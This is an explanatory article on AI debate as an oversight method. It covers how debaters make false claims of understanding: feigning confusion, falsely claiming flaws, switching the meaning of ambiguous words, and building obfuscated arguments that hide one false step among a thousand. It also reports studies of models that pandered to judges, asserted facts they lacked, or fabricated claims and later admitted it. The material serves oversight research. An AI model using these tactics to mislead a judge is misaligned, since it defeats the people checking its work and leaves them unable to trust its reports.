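# False Claims of Understanding in AI Debate: How They Arise, How to Weigh Them and How to Test Them

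## How AI debate works

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for the supervisor to check alone. Two AI systems argue against each other, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Developers can use the verdict to train the systems or to decide whether to accept an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

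Debate is meant to address a weakness in how developers train AI systems today. People rate a system's answers, and training pushes the system towards answers that earn high ratings. This works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) warns that people may lose that ability once AI systems match or exceed them on a wide range of tasks. In a debate, a second system of similar strength looks for flaws in the first system's answer, so the judge has to choose between two cases instead of solving the problem.

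The judge rules on arguments that he or she could not have produced and often cannot follow from end to end, and so relies on what the debaters say about each other's arguments. For example, one debater may say that it has read the proof and found an error, and the other may reply that the objection makes no sense. A debater's statement about whether it or its opponent has understood an argument is called a comprehension claim. Such claims can be false, and the judge cannot look inside a debater to check them.

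### The 2018 proposal

The original game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. One suggested instruction is that the winner is the debater "who said the most useful true thing".
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

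In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure after each of these turns and been wrong each time. A debater who switches to a new answer halfway, such as Hawaii, loses. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, compares the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

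Many later versions start from one answer instead of two. A proposer offers a solution, a critic responds to it, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model this way on mathematics problems. Their judge, a smaller model, votes eight times on each exchange. The proposer's reward is its share of the votes and the critic's is the remainder, so a six-to-two vote for the proposer gives them 0.75 and 0.25. In a longer variant, the proposer may also answer the critique before the vote.

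The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while an opponent can choose which part to challenge and needs only one flaw in one argument. If so, the game should settle into a state where both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and their experiment tested only a small part of it. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a judge who could not see the rest, and the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The programs could not make a comprehension claim, because they could only name a digit and reveal true pixels.

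Debates in ordinary language rely heavily on claims of understanding. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729, and Bob says that the lemma follows trivially from earlier results. They narrow the dispute to a four-line inference. Both accept the first three lines, but Alice rejects the last. A judge who knows basic logic, but none of the concepts, can see that the last line follows and rule for Bob. The judge treats the first three lines as settled because both debaters accepted them. If either debater accepted a line without understanding it, the verdict has less support than the judge thinks.

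The proposal also lets a debater say that it does not know. The judge should reward this only if the debater successfully argues that ignorance is justified. Otherwise a debater could win on any question by replying that nobody can know the answer.

### Why a limited judge might be enough

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI system supplies evidence for H to check, H can answer the questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found.

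Adding an opponent lets the judge decide still harder questions. Suppose Alice makes a statement x to support her answer to a question q, and Bob replies with y. Alice can be sure of winning if there is some x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1, where 1 means that the judge sides with her. Each further turn adds another "there is" for Alice or "for every" for Bob. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

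The paper illustrates this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that 78,500 primes lie below one million, when the true figure is 78,498. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob names a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, Bob names a wrong quarter, and after about twenty steps they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and test whether that number is prime.

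Nearly all the difficulty in this example lies in Bob's choices. To name the wrong half each time, he must know the right counts, and for numbers of n binary digits the range contains 2^n candidates. The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computation, so Bob can work out these counts. A real debater might be sure that the total is too high and still have to guess which half contains the error. This makes obfuscated arguments possible, which are long arguments for false conclusions in which neither side can feasibly locate the error. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

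Later work has tried to drop the assumption. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation, though for a narrower set of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for problems that break into sub-claims in a stable way, so that a small error in the sub-claims does not overturn the overall conclusion. The critic either shows that the proposer's breakdown is too fragile or contests one of the sub-claims. Other work examines how little the judge needs to read. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE/poly, a close relative of PSPACE, by consulting the transcript a number of times that grows only logarithmically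 with the question's length. However, a judge who reads less relies more on the debaters to point to the right part of the transcript.

### Training, use and the choice of sides

Debate was first proposed as a training method. The judge's verdict serves as a reward, and over many rounds an algorithm adjusts the debaters so that winning moves become more likely. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the system can stop once it has given its answer, so the user need never see an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would instead run both debaters during deployment, without a human judge, and trust the first one's output unless the second points out a flaw. The second debater can then block a good answer by wrongly reporting a flaw, or let a bad one through by missing a flaw. Buhl and colleagues would have developers continue the debates during deployment and keep retraining the debaters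 on the results.

In many experiments, researchers instruct existing models to play the roles, without training them to debate, and measure how often the judge is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe this as a proxy for what training would do. They add that their debaters had already been trained for honesty, which may handicap a model told to defend a wrong answer. The lack of debate training is a serious limit when studying claims of understanding, because training on the judge's verdicts may give a model different habits from the ones it already had.

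Experiments also differ in who picks the sides. In the 2018 proposal, each debater chooses what to argue, so nobody has to lie. Researchers often assign the sides instead, so one debater must defend the wrong answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave two copies of the same model a true and a false statement to defend. They also required each copy to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its side, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge on the same position. Such a rule maintains the disagreement, but it also discourages honest concessions.

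Letting debaters choose their sides changes the mixture of honest and dishonest argument. When sides are assigned, a debater's answer is correct 50% of the time by design. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) instead matched each model to the answer it would have given on its own, that answer was correct for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, went further and let the critic agree with the proposer.

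A debater that freely chooses its side may still be insincere. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues recorded models' opinions on moral and other contested questions, then described a judge with the opposite leaning and asked the models which side they wanted. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge. The paper also distinguishes being wrong from lying, which requires the speaker to believe the claim is false. Claims of understanding need the same care, because a debater on the correct side can still say it has followed an argument when it has not.

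Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer without an opponent. In the baseline used in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy artificially weak, so they let their consultant argue for its own solution. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. That person has no second debater to dispute a claim by the model that it has checked a calculation.

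### A short debate with its comprehension claims

The invented exchange below shows where these claims arise. The debate is about how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. The correct answer is 467. The judge can divide and add but has not attempted the count. Italics mark the comprehension claims.

The proposer answers 533. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, it says, and the sum is 533.

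The critic replies that this is too many. Only seven of the first fifteen numbers qualify, and the pattern repeats every fifteen numbers, so a thousand numbers should contain about 467. "There is a mistake in the argument," it adds, "but I cannot yet say where."

The proposer writes, "I do not understand what pattern is supposed to repeat." Both of its counts are correct, and it challenges the critic to name the wrong step.

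The critic answers, "*I have now found the error*." The sum counts 15 twice because 15 is on both lists. The critic adds, "*My opponent understood this all along.*"

The proposer replies, "*I see the point now*," and lowers its answer by one, to 532. The critic responds that 30 and 45 are also on both lists, as is every other multiple of 15. There are 66 multiples in all, and 533 minus 66 is 467.

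The judge can settle this debate without believing any of the italicised sentences. The judge can quickly confirm that 30 is divisible by both 3 and 5, and can check the figure of 66 with one division. But the judge can't tell whether the proposer was really puzzled by the repeating pattern or was stalling, since a confused model and a stalling one could have written the same words. Nor can the judge tell whether the critic had spotted the double counting from the start. This hardly matters in a debate about a count. But if the argument ran to hundreds of pages and the turns ran out before the debaters reached anything the judge could check, the italicised sentences might be most of what the judge had left to consider. Some judges rely on such statements even when they could check. In two of the five pairings of debater and judge that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge tended to treat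 the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of verifying it.

### Why identical debaters can report different things

The two debaters are often copies of the same model. Irving and colleagues recommend this because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. But one copy may not understand everything the other does, so when a debater says it is confused, the claim isn't suspect just because its opponent is the same model.

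Although the proposer and critic are copies of the same model, the critic may honestly fail to understand the proposer's argument. The copies share their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model turns input into output, but they receive different input. In the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the two work from different prompts, and each reasons in private before it writes. The critic sees the finished solution but not the reasoning behind it, so it may be unable to follow a step that the proposer spent most of its effort working out. Training also rewards the model for persuading the judge that a solution is right when it acts as proposer and wrong when it acts as critic, so the same model can learn to describe an argument as clear in one role and defective in the other.

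Irving and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap by giving each debater access to the other's activations, the internal values the model computed at earlier turns. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute". If a debater only pretended to be confused, the opponent would then know, but would still have to convince the judge.

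## What debaters can falsely say about understanding

To show the judge that a claim of understanding is false, a debater must first identify what the other side claimed. The sentence "I have found an error in step four" contains one claim about the argument, that step four is wrong, and another about the speaker, that it has found the mistake. The first can be true when the second is false. For example, a critic that read only the conclusion might pick step four at random and happen to be right. A judge who checks the step then learns that the argument fails, but may also wrongly conclude that the critic is a careful reader whose next objection deserves trust.

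Five kinds of comprehension claim matter most:

| Kind of claim | Typical wording | What would make it false | Honest statement that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to have understood and checked | "I have followed the proof and it holds." | The debater did not follow the proof, or did not check it. | The same words from a debater that did the work |
| Feigned misunderstanding | "I don't know what you mean." | The debater knows what the opponent means. | A reply to a question that really is unclear |
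| False flaw claim | "I have found an error in step four." | The debater has found no error. | A report of a real error, or of a sound step that the debater sincerely thinks is wrong |
| False concession | "You are right about that." | The debater thinks the point is wrong, or has not followed it. | A real change of mind |
| Charge of misreading | "That is not what I said." | The opponent described the debater's position correctly. | A correction of a real distortion |

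A debater may falsely claim to understand an argument for several reasons. The claim can give weight to an objection to an argument the debater could not follow, because a judge will discount an objection from a speaker who admits to being lost. It can make a difficult point look answered, as in "I have considered this and it changes nothing." It can also make a doubtful step look agreed. If the debater writes that both sides understand why step two holds, the opponent has to use part of a limited word count to dispute that step.

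A debater can pretend not to understand a question in order to avoid it when an honest answer would hurt its case. The debater loses a little credibility, but the opponent has to use up turns rephrasing the question, and the judge may start to blame the opponent for being unclear.

A debater can falsely claim a flaw in one sentence, while its opponent may need a paragraph to answer. The claim can also make the judge less likely to check. In the two pairings where debate did not help, Elasky and colleagues found that judges' verification rates fell by tens of percentage points when a critic was added to the transcript. Those critics may have been sincere, but an insincere critic would also benefit from judges checking less. Some experimenters order debaters to report flaws. Carro and colleagues did so in their 2026 experiments and also banned concessions. When a debater under such orders reports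 a flaw or refuses to concede, the judge learns very little about what it believes.

A debater may make a false concession to move the debate off a subject before the opponent reaches the weakest part of the debater's own case. It may also agree to hide that it cannot follow the argument. Agreement looks cooperative, so the judge has little reason to question it, and under some protocols the judge must take as true whatever both sides accept.

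A debater who alleges misreading is usually accusing the opponent of attacking a straw man. Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, define this as misrepresenting someone's position in order to refute it easily. The judge can use the transcript to compare what the first debater wrote with what the second one attacked. That makes this charge the easiest of the five to check, as long as the original wording had one clear meaning.

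### Lies, mistakes and unchecked assertions

A false claim of understanding is a lie only if the debater believes it to be false. The most widely accepted definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), also requires that the speaker intend the other person to believe the statement. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He believes the man is elsewhere, so he is lying, even though the man is in fact there. Likewise, a critic lies if it says a step in an argument is wrong while believing it is sound, even if the step is in fact wrong.

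The definition of a lie covers only statements. A debater that understands a question lies if it says "I do not understand the question", but not if it asks "What do you mean?", though the question can also deceive the judge. A true statement meant to mislead isn't a lie either, such as "I have read the whole proof" from a debater that read it without following it. A rule against lying would allow both, so a designer who wants to forbid feigned misunderstanding has to do so explicitly.

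A debater can also sincerely believe that it has followed a proof when it has misread a definition. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) sorts statements by whether the speaker is honest and whether the statement is true. Its four categories include honest mistakes and, as with Sartre's prisoner, dishonest statements that happen to be true.

To place a claim in this grid, we need to know what the speaker believes, and a language model may have no stable belief. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 contested questions, each repeatedly and in different words. They dropped every question on which any model changed its position when the wording changed, which left 145. Models may well be more consistent on less contested questions, such as whether a line of algebra follows.

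The grid also has no place for a speaker who believes neither the claim nor its denial. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such talk "bullshit", and *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies his account to language models. A bullshitter is indifferent to the truth, whereas a liar has to keep track of it to hide it. A debater that writes "step four is sound" without having looked at step four may have no view on whether it is sound. If it adds "I have checked", it also says something false about itself.

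Current models make unchecked assertions that can sound just like checked ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a work session in which Anthropic's model Fable 5 produced accurate tables from a set of result files. The model also misdescribed what one script did, wrongly said that a paper lacked a particular instrument, and analysed how hostile reviewers might attack the paper, relying on a structure it had never verified. Its tone was the same throughout, so a judge listening for hesitation would have heard none. The author noticed inconsistencies and challenged the model, which then admitted making up all three. This was only one session, and it was not a debate.

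Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, devised a way to measure indifference to truth. They estimate the probability p that a model assigns to a statement by asking it a multiple-choice question, and compare this with its explicit claim y, which is 1 if the model calls the statement true and 0 if it calls it false. Their index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. A model that reports its beliefs has an r near 1, and a model that systematically lies has an r near −1. Both score near 0 on the index, because what they say depends on what they believe. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores near 1.

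In one of their experiments, a model played a shopping assistant, and it sometimes had no information on whether a product had the feature the customer wanted. In these cases, the original model claimed the product had the feature 20.9% of the time, while a version trained on human feedback to satisfy users did so 84.5% of the time. Liang and colleagues concluded that the trained model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. The experiment used a small 2024 model and concerned shopping, so the percentages do not carry over to debate, but a debater trained on a judge's approval is under similar pressure.

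An unchecked assertion can also be correct by luck. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) reports an experiment in which models saw a small table with one missing entry, were told that missing meant unknown, and could make one lookup that would settle the question. Qwen3-32B presented an answer as established without the needed evidence in 33 of 512 responses, while Gemma 4 used the lookup every time. In a separate set of 64 cases, Qwen gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 10 were wrong and 11 happened to be right. A judge who later confirms a debater's conclusion therefore still doesn't know whether the debater checked it.

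Bronder also continued each of the 33 cases in different ways. The model withdrew its answer all 33 times when the lookup returned a value that undermined it, and never when the lookup returned nothing useful. The tasks were artificial and had no opponent, but the result suggests that a debater who thinks the other side has not checked something should quote the relevant line instead of just asking "Are you sure?"

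### The physics debates at OpenAI

The best-documented case of feigned misunderstanding comes from debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, using human experts as stand-ins for advanced AI systems. One expert honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one and could use any trick. A judge without their expertise had to decide who was right.

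The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, but did not report reaching this target. In the earliest version, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and the judges were workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The team suspected that these workers were rushing, but the method still did not work reliably with motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

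One of the questions was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. It stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. The air weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice weighs the same as the whole cube did and fills the space the cube had taken up below the surface.

In a debate about icebergs of this sort, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater replied, "What do you mean by the density varying?" They asked whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant, then asked why the honest answer was the same for two cases with different densities. Barnes and colleagues explain that the dishonest debater was only pretending not to understand.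 They did not want to answer, so they stalled and used the new question to try to take control of the debate.

They wanted to avoid the question because an air bubble is an extreme case of uneven density, and a plain "yes" would have conceded much of their case. The reply was also reasonable, since ice of varying density might or might not have the same average density as before, and the honest debater had not said which. But the distinction makes no difference, which shows that the reply was evasive. As long as the ice floats, it displaces its own weight of water and the level stays the same. A debater who wanted to help could have said so in one line. A judge who knows no physics cannot see this, and will probably take the reply for a careful request for detail.

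Barnes and colleagues knew that the confusion was fake because they had assigned the debaters' roles. They describe the tactic and give this example, but do not report how often it occurred or fooled a judge. The exchange shows that a person trying to win dishonestly will feign misunderstanding, but not how often an AI debater would.

The dishonest debaters also evaded by ignoring questions, saying that a question was too vague to answer, or repeating the most appealing part of their argument. *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, adds deliberate misinterpretation of the opponent. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described one form of this, in which a debater whose mistake has come under attack "pretends that the other debater was referring to something else".

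Filan asked whether this was just a problem of human comprehension, which a cleverer judge could overcome. Barnes thought it was more than that. Suppose two physicists argue about a problem you do not understand at all, and each says the other's argument has a flaw. You have no way to know which supposed flaw to look into, however closely you read.

### How ambiguity makes the pretence believable

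A debater's claim to be confused is easier to believe when the words really are unclear. The physics debaters often needed the phrase "the iceberg's displacement", which is ambiguous though it sounds precise. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air bubble. "Displacement" can mean the space that the ice takes up below the waterline, or the larger volume of water that its weight pushes aside. Even "weight" has two meanings here, because the air around the iceberg slightly buoys it up. Any of these differences can decide whether a sentence about displacement is true.

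A dishonest debater can use an ambiguous term to defend an argument that fails on every reading. One such debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The argument has the form "X is true, and X implies Y", where X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over". If "the iceberg" means only the ice, X is true, but Y does not follow, because the ice is filling space that the air used to fill. If it means the ice and the air together, Y would follow, but X is false. The debater says they meant the ice alone when the opponent attacks X, and the ice and the air together when the opponent attacks the step from X to Y.

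With each switch, the dishonest debater accuses the other of misreading: "You have misunderstood me, I was talking about the ice." The judge cannot refute this from the transcript, because the original sentence fits both meanings. The judge also cannot simply rule against whoever is ambiguous, because an honest debater with little space will be ambiguous too. The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but the explanation uses up space and is hard to follow, and Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably.

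Asking a debater which meaning they intended works when there are only two. If a concept takes more text to define than the judge can read, some ambiguity will remain after every clarification, and a dishonest debater can keep switching to whichever meaning helps them. The team's main remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate that has not seen the later arguments.

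Sometimes the physics problem itself was worded unclearly. For these cases the team added a neutral "question-definer" who told the debaters what the problem meant. This person knew no more physics than the judge and saw neither the debate nor the answer. With a question-definer, a debater has less excuse for claiming not to understand what the problem asks.

### Structured rounds

To stop debaters from evading, the OpenAI team replaced free text with a fixed sequence of moves:

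1. Both debaters write their arguments at the same time. Each argument contains two to four supporting claims and fits within 250 characters.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection it has received. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.
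5. The debate ends when no challenged objection remains or when it reaches a set number of rounds. The judge decides who won the last round, and that settles the whole debate.

The rounds narrow a dispute as in Irving and colleagues' prime-counting game. Suppose the dishonest debater says that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The next round is about their claim that five of these are no greater than 10, when only four are, and the round after that is about their claim that two primes lie "between 5 and 10".

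A debater in this format must concede or challenge an awkward objection, and cannot respond with "What do you mean?" But the primes example shows that claims can still be ambiguous. If "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5, the only prime in the range is 7 and the claim is false. If it includes 5, the claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice to reach a total of five. The honest debater still needs an answer to a clarifying question to know which meaning to attack.

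The rounds also do not make flaw claims or concessions sincere. Barnes and colleagues point out that a debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection that has a better than 10% chance of succeeding, whether or not it believes the objection. An honest debater may also concede an objection even when it is sure that the objection is wrong. It does better to concede if, for example, it expects to win 80% of the time by conceding but 70% of the time if the objection decides the whole debate.

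A dishonest debater could make several claims that were each true but together suggested a false conclusion, which left the opponent with no single claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which overall answer the round's claims support, and let the debaters dispute that as well. A dishonest debater could also keep steering the debate back to the same pointless question, so the team deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic. Barnes told Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can take this deduction several times, because reaching the mistake wins the debate and makes up for the lost points. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points without ever finding a mistake.

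The team had only a partial remedy for a debater that would not answer. Such a debater might reply to every clarifying question that none of the options was quite right. The team hoped that the honest debater could then rephrase the question and show the judge the evasive replies. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, recommends borrowing from competitive human debating, which already has many formats with distinct rules.

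None of the team's rules dealt with obfuscated arguments, because the rounds work only if the honest debater knows which claim to object to.

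## When a debater cannot find the flaw

A debater can know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. For example, a critic that has proved the answer is 12 can be certain that a thousand-step argument for 13 contains an error. If it cannot find the error, it can truthfully say "There is an error, but I cannot say where". Such a statement is an unlocated flaw claim.

If a critic always lost when it said an argument was flawed but could not locate the error, a dishonest proposer could win by making its argument too long for anyone to search. But if the judge always believed the critic, a dishonest critic could defeat any long, sound argument by claiming it had a flaw. Barnes and colleagues ran into the first problem in 2019. Their rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, and a dishonest debater could exploit this with "some very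 large and slightly flawed argument".

### The Bernoulli debate

In one of the physics debates, Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was confident that without friction both jets must travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Any correct argument for unequal jets therefore had to involve friction or some other loss of energy.

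As the dishonest debater, she found an argument that involved neither. By the Bernoulli principle, a fluid that loses no energy and stays at the same height has lower pressure where it flows faster. Applied to the pipes, this suggested that one had higher pressure and so should squirt water farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not point to the mistake.

The dishonest side did not know where the mistake was either. Cross-examination would not have helped, since it can only bring out what a debater knows. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on the judge preferring the simpler perpetual motion argument. They wanted the judge to settle one very small claim, because they doubted that judges could compare the overall strength of two large arguments in a field they did not understand.

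### What makes an argument obfuscated

In their December 2020 follow-up, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often create arguments like this one. An obfuscated argument, as they define it, meets four conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of wrong steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to find a wrong step.
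- Neither debater knows where the wrong steps are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Some honest arguments lead to the same exchange. Both debaters know that the conclusion is true, but the argument is long, and a few errors anywhere in it would invalidate it. The dishonest critic then says that the argument contains such errors but claims not to know where they are.

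| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | False | True |
| Honest debater | The critic | The proposer |
| What the proposer says | An error is unlikely enough that you should trust the argument. | The same |
| What the critic says | An error is likely enough that you should not, but I cannot locate it. | The same |
| What the judge finds on checking a step | The step is almost always correct. | The step is always correct. |

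The judge cannot see the first two rows and learns very little from the last. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will miss the error 98% of the time.

An honest proposer can also argue that the critic would have found an error if there were one. Barnes and Christiano therefore add that the two situations look alike only if the proposer cannot convince the judge of this. The proposer may fail to do so because the claim is false, because it does not know whether the claim is true, or because it knows this from having seen many similar arguments and cannot turn that experience into an argument. How much a critic's failure to find an error should count depends on its find rate, the probability that it finds an error when there is one.

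### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Computers can quickly prove that the number is not prime, but nobody has found the two primes.

The debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which reports that the number is composite, and then proves that the test is reliable. The proof has two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test always identifies composites correctly. The dishonest debater picks a number X and replies:

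1. None of the primes below X divides RSA-2048.
2. None of the primes above X does either.
3. So RSA-2048 has no prime factors.

This argument is easy to attack if taken literally. When a number is the product of two different primes, one is below its square root and the other is above it, so the second claim is false whenever X is below the square root, and the first is false whenever X is above it. The dishonest debater can repair the argument by claiming instead that there is no prime factor below X and none between X and the square root. Together, these claims would still prove the conclusion, because every composite number has a prime factor no greater than its square root.

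The dishonest debater chooses X so that each claim seems equally likely to be the false one. The honest debater can then say only that one of them must be wrong. If it could reliably say which, it could keep halving the range and find the factor after about a thousand steps. But the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that either the lemma or the step from the lemma to the test must be wrong, and that it does not know which.

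If the debaters break either argument into smaller steps, they eventually reach a statement that one of them calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. The judge can tell the arguments apart only by checking enough of the honest proof to be confident that it has no errors. Barnes and Christiano point out that a developer who could run this many checks would not need a debate. Both debaters could instead write out their whole proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

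They also explain why this example is too easy and would probably not make a real debate fail. Proving that the test works is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so the honest debater might convince the judge that the opponent would have found any error in the proof, whereas nobody should expect either debater to find the factors. A judge could also learn to reject arguments of the dishonest form. In other cases it is harder to tell the honest argument from the dishonest one, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

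Whether an argument is obfuscated also depends on who is debating. The same trick would have worked with a smaller number, RSA-896, until September 2026. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher factored it that month using the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors. An honest debater can now name the factors. RSA-2048 had still not been factored on 1 December 2026, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*. Stronger debaters can find more errors, but a dishonest one can then choose a harder problem.

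### One false claim among a thousand

A dishonest debater can use formal logic to hide an error as deeply as it likes. Suppose it wants to defend a false statement F. It picks a statement A that seems 50% likely to be true, then claims both A and A ⇒ F. The second claim means "if A, then F", and is false only when A is true and F is false. Together, the two claims would prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, which is A ⇒ F if A is true and A itself if it is not.

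The debater then defends each claim in the same way. To defend A, it picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims that B ⇒ A and that (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, which we can call G, it picks a statement C and claims that C ⇒ G and that (C ⇒ G) ⇒ G. Exactly one of these four claims is false:

| The facts | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
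| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ G |
| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ G) ⇒ G |

If A, B and C are independent and each is 50% likely to be true, each claim has a 25% chance of being the false one. Each further round of splitting doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. After ten rounds, the argument is a tree with 1,024 claims at the bottom, called leaves. The debate follows one path from the top to a leaf. An honest debater who has to guess at every fork will reach the false leaf about once in a thousand tries. To have a 95% chance of reaching it, the debaters would need to follow about 3,070 random paths, which is three times as many checks as reading every leaf once.

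Debaters can do this without logical symbols. In Barnes and Christiano's general recipe, the dishonest debater looks for a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The sub-claim must be strong enough to support the answer and must sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then makes two claims, that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the process for each.

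A debater can also hide errors in arguments about counting. Suppose the dishonest debater in the prime-counting game knows the right total and claims slightly more. Barnes and colleagues describe how it can estimate the count for each half of the range and split the excess evenly between them. An honest debater with equally rough estimates has to guess which half to challenge. The excess shrinks each time the range is split, so once the debaters reach a range small enough to count exactly, the dishonest debater's figure for it is probably correct.

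### Evidence from physics debates and language models

Researchers had known for years that debate could fail if finding the best move took too much computation. Barnes and Christiano observed that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this problem. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could create it for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In each, they found no easier way to find the flaw than to look at every claim.

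The honest arguments written for comparison were also long and fragile. One already had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. Among its lowest-level claims, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which was probably too much to ask. In another argument, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had examined one claim, because the writer had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it.

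Barnes and Christiano considered whether a judge could spot an obfuscated argument by noticing that it doesn't match how the debater reached its belief. But an honest expert's argument may not match their thinking either, because experts often reach an answer through an intuitive shortcut and must then either justify the intuition to the judge or build a longer argument without it.

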